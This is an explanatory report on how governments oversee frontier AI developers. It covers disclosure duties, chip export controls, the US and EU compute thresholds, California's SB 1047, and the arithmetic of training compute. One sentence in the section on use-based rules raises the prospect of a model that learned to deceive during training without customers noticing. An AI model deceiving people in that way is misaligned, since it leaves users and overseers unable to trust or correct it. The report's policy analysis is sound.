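# Overseeing Frontier AI Through Disclosure Duties and Technical Bottlenecks

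## What disclosure and bottlenecks are meant to achieve

Frontier AI oversight is the effort of governments to watch, and sometimes restrain, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Few companies build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Some of the harms that most worry governments, such as help with building biological weapons or large automated cyberattacks, would probably come from these companies' products first. Most of the AI industry makes other things, such as spam filters and software that processes insurance claims.

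A government can try to oversee frontier AI developers and leave everyone else alone. One family of designs does this with disclosure duties and bottlenecks, which Caputo (2025) treats as separate tools in a working paper on frontier regulation. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to tell the public or a regulator something about a model, a risk or an incident. A bottleneck is a scarce input or service that developers cannot easily avoid, such as advanced chips, and that a regulator can use to watch or restrict them.

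Laws have no common name for frontier models. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that these terms are not synonymous, so a model can fall under one law and outside another.

### How a frontier model is made and served

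Producing frontier AI starts with specialised chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A data centre links thousands of them together. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent computing power from a cloud provider.

The model is a very large network of numerical connections, whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network does its task well. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The next stage, post-training, refines the model. Developers show it worked examples, or reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming. They then build a product around the model, with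 filters, web access and other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models.

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. It also uses computing power, and reasoning systems use much more because they write out long intermediate steps before answering.

Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. They can then monitor use, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Alternatively, they can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored. Before either kind of release, a developer may use the model internally for months, and outsiders know little about that period.

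| Stage | What happens | What a regulator could see or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Suppliers sell specialised processors | Sales, exports and the location of chips |
| Data centre | An owner or cloud provider runs the chips in large clusters | Who rents a large cluster, and for what |
| Pretraining | The model learns from a very large body of data | The planned size of the training run; protection of the weights against theft |
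| Later training | The developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour | Test results and safeguards |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff put the model to work | Reports on use and on incidents |
| Release through servers | Customers send requests to the developer's machines | Tests before release, conditions on access, records of misuse, withdrawal |
| Release as open weights | Anyone can download and run the model | Tests before release; afterwards little more than download counts |

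Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few firms do it, and the early stages look like good places for a check. A cheaper route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning a model this way, a figure that excludes pretraining. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it can spread frontier abilities to people who never went through the expensive stages.

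### The regulator's problem

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they told the public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks and 15 percent for the effects of the models once in use. The last figure is low partly because developers may not have the information, especially when they publish open weights. A company under a disclosure duty cannot report what it has never measured, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues also want outside testers and a system for reporting harmful events.

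The kind of harm at issue makes the gap worse. A regulator of cars can count crashes and adjust the rules, but there are no such statistics for a catastrophe that happens once or has not happened yet, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst cases are. Bommasani and colleagues answer that evidence can be gathered before the harm occurs, since no one has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. That is partly right, but the physics of a bomb is much better understood than the behaviour of a new model, and modelling or laboratory tests of AI leave more room for dispute.

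Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, came away sceptical of governments trying to close the gap by writing detailed safety rules straight away. Their participants had discussed mandatory security practices, set tests for dangerous capabilities and licences to train frontier models. But the industry had no mature practice to write into law, the agencies had few people who understood the technology, and heavy rules would tempt developers to build systems that fell just outside them. There was also no agreed set of tests to require. Toner and Fist proposed instead that developers first report the tests they already run, and that regulators later turn the good ones into requirements.

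Caputo has a related worry about rules based on technical assumptions that may not last, such as the assumption that better models will always come from larger pretraining runs. When the technique changes, the rule will target the wrong thing. Delay is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Disclosure appeals to people on both sides of the dilemma because it is an early action that mainly produces evidence.

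### Five ways to regulate

Licensing requires a company to get permission before it builds or releases a model. Caputo's example is the "Negative List" in a draft Chinese AI law, which would require developers to get a permit for the kinds of AI listed. A licence can prevent harm, but the official who grants it has to know what a safe model looks like, and governments lack that knowledge. The US government has ruled out licensing for now. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and, as TechTarget reported in *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), barred its use for mandatory licensing.

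Liability, by contrast, lets a company act as it judges best but makes it answer in court if its carelessness causes harm. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to do so. Liability spares the government from writing technical rules, but it is less effective for harms so large that the company could never pay for them.

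Use-based rules apply where AI is used. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments and risk management plans for AI that materially affects a person's access to things such as jobs, banking and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such rules apply very broadly. Under the bill's text, they argue, a business might have owed an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. They also doubt that use-based rules address the risks specific to frontier models, since a customer is unlikely to notice that a model learned to deceive during training.

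Disclosure duties let developers choose their safety measures but require them to describe those measures. A simple example is a registry of large models, discussed by Toner and Fist, in which developers would report the amount of computing power used in training, key facts about data and design, test results and security practices. The regulator would decide which of these to publish. California's 2025 frontier AI law is the best-known enacted example of disclosure duties.

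Bottleneck controls restrict something developers need. US export controls on advanced chips are the standard example. Sellers need permission to ship the chips to certain countries, so the US government can slow foreign developers over whom it has no legal authority. This also involves a permit, but the permit is for the chip, so officials don't have to judge the model a buyer might train on it.

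### Information and leverage

Disclosure gives overseers information, and a bottleneck gives them leverage to make a developer do something it would rather not do. Either can be of limited use without the other.

When a developer publishes a weak safety plan, or later waters down a strong one, the public can see it, but any consequences depend on whether customers, insurers, journalists, courts or legislators act. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI is a US advocacy group that campaigns for binding standards, so it has reason to stress the failures. But Bommasani and colleagues, who are friendlier to disclosure, also call transparency a means to accountability that often needs independent checks, and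 they take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which publication replaces improvement. They do think disclosure can create pressure without a regulator's order, because a firm that falls behind its rivals is easy to spot once companies publish their practices and outsiders verify them.

Officials can have leverage without information. An official who can block a chip shipment, for example, does not learn from the shipping papers what the buyer means to train. The public, in turn, may not learn how officials use their power, as events in the United States in 2026 showed. The June order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By mid-July, however, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the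 administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government finalised its testing framework in August, but in September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had still not released the text. Control over release had become a bottleneck in practice, and outsiders could not tell what requirements a developer had to meet.

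The two instruments can also support each other. If cloud providers must establish who rents very large amounts of computing power, a regulator can compare those customers with the developers that have filed reports and ask any that haven't filed why. A bottleneck lasts only while complying with it is less burdensome than avoiding it, so the rules have to stay moderate. Toner and Fist warned that onerous rules on large clusters of advanced chips could push developers towards scattered or older hardware, which is much harder to monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that distillation and training across several sites have since made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

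### What triggers oversight, and what oversight requires

Debates about frontier AI often conflate two parts of a law. The trigger is the rule that determines which companies or models the law covers, and the duty is what the covered companies must then do.

A trigger can be based on the size of a model, usually through a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations used in training. It can also be based on a company's spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Other triggers depend on what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) tied its definition to dangerous capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under the US order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capability to identify "covered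 frontier models". ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, combines triggers and would cover developers that both train a model above a compute threshold and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

Any of these could be paired with a light duty or a heavy one. A company above the $1 billion line might have to publish a yearly report or admit government examiners. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that they largely agree on what developers must do but disagree on what the rules cover. So when critics of Senate Bill 1047 showed that its compute threshold would catch the wrong models, they gave a good reason to change the threshold. Whether developers should owe a duty of reasonable care is a separate question.

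The questions do overlap on timing. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but learns its test results only once a model exists and the model's effect on society only after release. A law cannot sensibly impose duties about training data on a company that discovers it is covered after the model is on sale. This problem is worst for capability triggers. They fit the purpose of the law best, but as Anderljung and colleagues concede, someone must assess the danger before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability makes a developer subject to regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

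Company-based triggers are easier to apply in advance, but Bommasani and colleagues are wary of the usual ones. A headcount rule could miss small firms with very capable models, such as DeepSeek, and catch a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. A rule that counts only spending on AI research would exclude the manufacturer but still miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply.

### Two kinds of burden

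Every design imposes burdens, including compliance costs and intrusion. Compliance costs are the money, staff time and delay involved in meeting a rule, such as legal fees, extra tests, paperwork or a postponed launch. Intrusion is a rule's interference with speech, privacy, property and research, regardless of how much compliance costs. A duty to publish risk assessments compels a company to speak. A duty to describe training methods may expose trade secrets, and disclosing details of security practices may help an attacker. Checks on who rents computing power affect customers who have done nothing wrong, including researchers who would rather not explain an unfinished project. Caputo argues that closer monitoring of computing power is more intrusive. A provider can count rented chips without knowing much about a customer, but has to look into the customer's work to learn what the chips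 are doing.

Bommasani and colleagues think early disclosure rules can keep both burdens low because companies already produce much of the information for their own use, facts that competitors know are no longer secrets, and sensitive material can go to the government alone. They note that, under free-speech law, US courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that calls for subjective judgments. A duty to report how much computing power went into a model is therefore easier to defend than a duty to give an opinion on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, though the regulator may most want the opinion.

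The work needed to comply with a requirement doesn't necessarily rise with the amount of information it exposes. An identity check may cost a cloud provider very little but expose a great deal about its customers, while a confidential outside audit can occupy a developer's engineers for weeks and reveal almost nothing to the public.

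## 2022 to 2024: Computing power becomes the point of control

In a little over two years, governments made computing power, or compute, the basis for several kinds of rules. The US restricted exports of the chips that provide compute. The US and the EU then decided which developers had to submit reports and conduct safety tests based on how much compute they used to train a model. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar threshold and heavier duties, but the governor vetoed it.

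### Why compute is easier to govern than data or talent

AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to regulate any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies produce it. The paper's 19 contributors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, disagreed about which compute policies were desirable.

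Large AI clusters are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud division announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Clusters like this fill buildings the size of several football fields and need permits and a large allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images would show most of them, although a determined state could put one underground. Finding the building doesn't reveal which models are inside, since most large data centres also do ordinary computing.

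Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one customer is using it, nobody else can. Published algorithms and datasets are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data, but they have no comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and differ between fields.

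The supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest patterns onto silicon. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues caution that these market shares could change, and governments' leverage would change with them.

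A check on training is more practical than a check on use because training needs a large cluster of chips. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, which a regulator would struggle to find, and theft or an open release can put copies anywhere.

### Scaling laws and predictable progress

A regulator that controls chips can learn much about models only if more compute reliably produces better ones. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between what goes into training and how well the resulting model performs.

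Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of words into which developers split text. The team then measured each model's loss, meaning its error when it predicts the next token of a text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew, while details such as the depth or width of the network made little difference. For compute, with the other ingredients in good proportion, the relationship was roughly

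loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent. This gain is modest, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could test small models and forecast how a much larger one would perform. Later research changed the recommended balance between model size and data, but the general finding that scale improves performance still held.

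Developers doubled the compute used to train notable models about every six months, according to Sastry and colleagues, increasing it by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

Loss is a technical score, though, and regulators care about abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from LawAI, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Some researchers think such jumps appear partly because nearly correct answers earn no credit. Even if they are right, a regulator who knows a model's compute can guess how capable it will be in general but cannot tell whether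 it will have a particular dangerous skill.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a measure but call it a "very crude proxy for risk". They do so because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

### Chip export controls, 2022 to 2025

The US government first used this leverage against China. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' purchases of the chips most useful for AI and of the equipment and software needed to make them. The rule exempted consumer products such as gaming chips, in line with a policy officials called "small yard, high fence".

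The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing performance but slower connections, which it could legally sell in China. On October 17, 2023, the department dropped the connection-speed test and set limits on performance and on performance relative to chip size, which brought the A800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to other countries from which buyers might pass chips on. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, to the controls and restricted dealings with about 140 more companies.

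The evidence on whether the controls were working was mixed when Sastry and colleagues reviewed it in early 2024. China had stockpiled equipment and retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking. Huawei had put an advanced Chinese-made chip into its phones, which some commentators took as a sign that the controls were speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Others replied that China had been pursuing that goal long before 2022. Enforcement was also in serious doubt because officials had few ways to track a chip after its sale.

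In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries fell into a middle tier with national caps, which the White House put at about 50,000 advanced chips per country, although governments and companies that met security conditions could obtain more. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

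Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. This middle tier was the most ambitious part of the rule and would have imposed the most on friendly governments and American sellers. The earlier controls on China were separate and stayed in place.

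### Thresholds in Washington and Brussels

Chip controls gave the government little information about American developers. Before late 2023, officials usually learned of a new frontier model when the public did. President Biden tried to change that with Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which set a compute threshold for reporting. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

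For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the main threshold would have missed them. At least one existing model already seemed to exceed the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good measure for these models, because the evidence for scaling laws in biology is thin, data quality matters more, and very many laboratories can afford the computing.

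The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is the combined peak speed of roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At that rate a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs more slowly. The order (Federal Register, 2023) used the same figures to define when cloud providers would have to report a foreign customer's training run, until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition.

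President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but CSIS found that its 10^26 threshold remained the reference point for most state bills on frontier AI. CSIS also found that the threshold had been a benchmark for EU negotiators working on their own rules for frontier models at around the same time as the order.

The EU's negotiators chose a lower figure. Under the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the EU wanted to cover the existing frontier, while the American order was meant for models beyond it. In July 2024 the EU threshold already covered one model whose developer had officially reported its training compute,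 Inflection-2, and by outside estimates several others, including GPT-4.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The developer may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by presenting evidence that its model poses none despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its number of users, and can change the threshold. The American order also left its thresholds open to revision, but it had no comparable way to cover a model below them.

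In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count about fifteen models between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds and three above 10^26. A law would therefore reach about eighteen models with the lower threshold but only three with the higher one.

### Working out a model's training compute

Developers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

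Kaplan and colleagues explain where the six comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change. This pass takes about twice as many operations, or four, so the total is six operations per parameter for every token.

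Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little more than a third of the American one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports similar figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its reported training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP matches the formula.

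The table compares it with GPT-3, whose figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and with Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model listed in *UberWeb* (2026). The last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | US line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
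| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Worked example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Larger model | 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took more than five times the compute because it was trained on far more text. A threshold based on parameters alone could therefore cover GPT-3 but miss Qwen3-8B.

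Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of counting only those active parameters in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example used 40 billion for each token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

Rules also differ on which training counts. The EU adds up the computing power used for everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it, and about 14 percent in the largest general case they knew of. At those proportions, the choice would rarely have changed which thresholds a model crossed, and adding 14 percent would leave the worked example between the same two thresholds.

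A regulator can check the answer by working out how many chips it would require. One A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so the example would need at least 190,000 chip-weeks, such as 19,000 chips for ten weeks. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the true number would be higher. Cloud providers already bill by chip and hour, so they could confirm a developer's figure.

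### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They hold that a crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notification and testing, while burdensome or permanent restrictions should wait for better evidence. For instance, a developer might have to guard its weights closely during training but could relax that security once tests showed the model to be harmless.

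Other fields of regulation also use thresholds as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires special risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators use that threshold to decide which platforms to examine, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous when it reaches it.

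Compute works well as a threshold because it is known in advance and hard to game. With a given method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will ordinarily get a weaker model, which defeats the purpose of avoiding it. By contrast, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a developer could deliberately do badly on a capability test without making the model less capable, and that evaluators using different methods may disagree about whether a model crosses a capability threshold.

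Compute thresholds spare small firms because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap rental of H100 chips and excluding staff and experiments. A university group or start-up that cannot spend millions on a single training run will not cross the EU threshold by accident, and it does not need legal advice to know that. But the level of the threshold matters a great deal. In 2017, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and more than 200 had by the time LawAI's article appeared.

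This protection weakens over time. The computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that pace a run of 10^26 operations would cost in seven years what 10^25 costs now. Better algorithms, meanwhile, let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Regulators therefore have reason to raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, so that it doesn't catch small firms, but also to lower it as algorithms improve, so that it doesn't miss capable models. Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction isn't obvious, and rely on regulators to keep revising the number and to add other measures. The threshold's usefulness depends on that work, and critics soon argued that training compute was losing its connection with capability altogether.

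### Senate Bill 1047

California nearly attached much heavier duties to a compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed the final version in late August by wide margins.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener's side added the cost condition to keep the bill from covering smaller companies as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, however, a developer could have passed 10^26 operations for $70 million and still been exempt. The bill also treated a modified version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

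Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Open-source developers objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines, and amendments limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care and imposed separate duties on operators of large computing clusters. Amendments in August removed a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges.

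Supporters called the bill light-touch, but experts told CSIS that even strong European advocates of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time, and EU legislators had never considered a mandatory shutdown power. The bill's threshold was also much more than a first filter in Heim and Koessler's sense, because crossing it would have triggered shutdown and audit duties regardless of the model's test results.

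Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He argued that by targeting only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether AI was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

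The point about small models is sound, and defenders of thresholds concede it. It is a reason to add other triggers, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate models below its threshold. The point about use is weaker against this bill, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant. Use does matter for discrimination and privacy, as when a system handles loan applications or medical records. Newsom's preferred test, actual risk, also requires evidence that nobody has when training begins. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted outside experts, and their work led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.

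## 2024 to early 2025: Reasoning models weaken the case for training scale

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, which clearly outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that many people had expected OpenAI's next advance to come from a much larger training run than GPT-4's. Instead, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models come from the largest training runs, and within a few months several developments had put that assumption in doubt.

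### How capability separated from pretraining compute

Pretraining seemed to be stalling by late 2024. Journalists reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used about 15 trillion. A shortage could therefore explain the disappointing runs only if much of the remaining text was poor or hard to obtain. Money was also a limit, because training a model 20 times as large on 20 times as much text would take 400 times the compute. Other observers denied that pretraining had stalled.

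Reasoning models offered another way to improve performance. The same o1 model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so its performance depends on inference compute as well as training compute. A threshold that counts only training compute misses the gains from inference. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. Epoch AI thinks these mini models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put them below even the EU threshold.

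DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, months after OpenAI released o1. R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, although CSIS notes that the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. DeepSeek had reproduced the main advance of the previous autumn without OpenAI's help and despite US chip controls. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models as probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and none of them were DeepSeek's.

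Developers also began to use synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. For example, a developer might have an existing model produce thousands of worked solutions, then train a new model on them. This eases the shortage of text by using compute to produce data, but the compute used to run the old model may not be counted in the new model's training total. Distillation creates a similar gap, because the new model learns from a stronger model that took far more compute to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies fine-tuning as another gap, since it can change what a model can do while barely changing its training compute total.

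Large pretraining runs still mattered. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on a pretrained model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training compute still indicated roughly which companies could reach the frontier, but it had become a poor guide to which of two models was more capable.

### Hooker's critique

Two months before o1 appeared, Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises Hooker's essay for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

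Hooker disputes both steps of the reasoning behind thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. On capability, the primer notes that developers can improve a model without more compute by removing duplicate or low-quality text from its training data, or by letting it look things up or use other software. Some of the biggest advances came from new designs, such as the transformer, the type of network behind the boom in language models since 2017. The primer also lists small models that beat much larger ones on public leaderboards. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B.

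These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they rank models by parameters, while the thresholds count operations. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on so much text that training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. The larger models in the examples are also older. The comparisons do show that developers learn to get more from each operation, which defenders of thresholds accept.

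On risk, the primer makes much the same points as Newsom's veto message did two months later about small models and the setting in which a model is used. It adds that a model's danger also depends on its training data and its developer's safety work. Its claim that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds was probably true of the American threshold but not of the EU's.

Cohere's recommendations are milder than its criticism. It asks governments to consider other measures alongside or instead of compute, let thresholds change over time, and define more clearly which operations count toward them.

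### What counts as training compute

The choice of which operations to count hardly mattered when pretraining made up nearly all of the total. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to rise. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and post-training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. That model exceeds the American threshold only if post-training counts, and Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining.

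Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that a law would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a developer may repeat some work. It may also try an experimental technique that adds nothing to the model. It is unclear whether the compute used in either case should count toward the threshold. If models come to learn continuously after release, all the compute used to run them might count as training, and very many models would eventually cross the threshold. The hardest case involves AI that does AI research. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful new model below the threshold, lawmakers must decide whether the new model is covered too.

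Legislators could settle the question of restarts in a sentence. Continuous learning is harder, because many duties apply before release and assume that training has finished by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions can be answered, but they worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in the next, and that developers will count compute in whatever way keeps them below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records, which would be expensive for both them and developers and might not make anyone safer.

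### Updating thresholds and keeping them as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds had offered them only as a first filter, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them simple but imprecise. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use both. They also suggest more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, each of its operations counts double.

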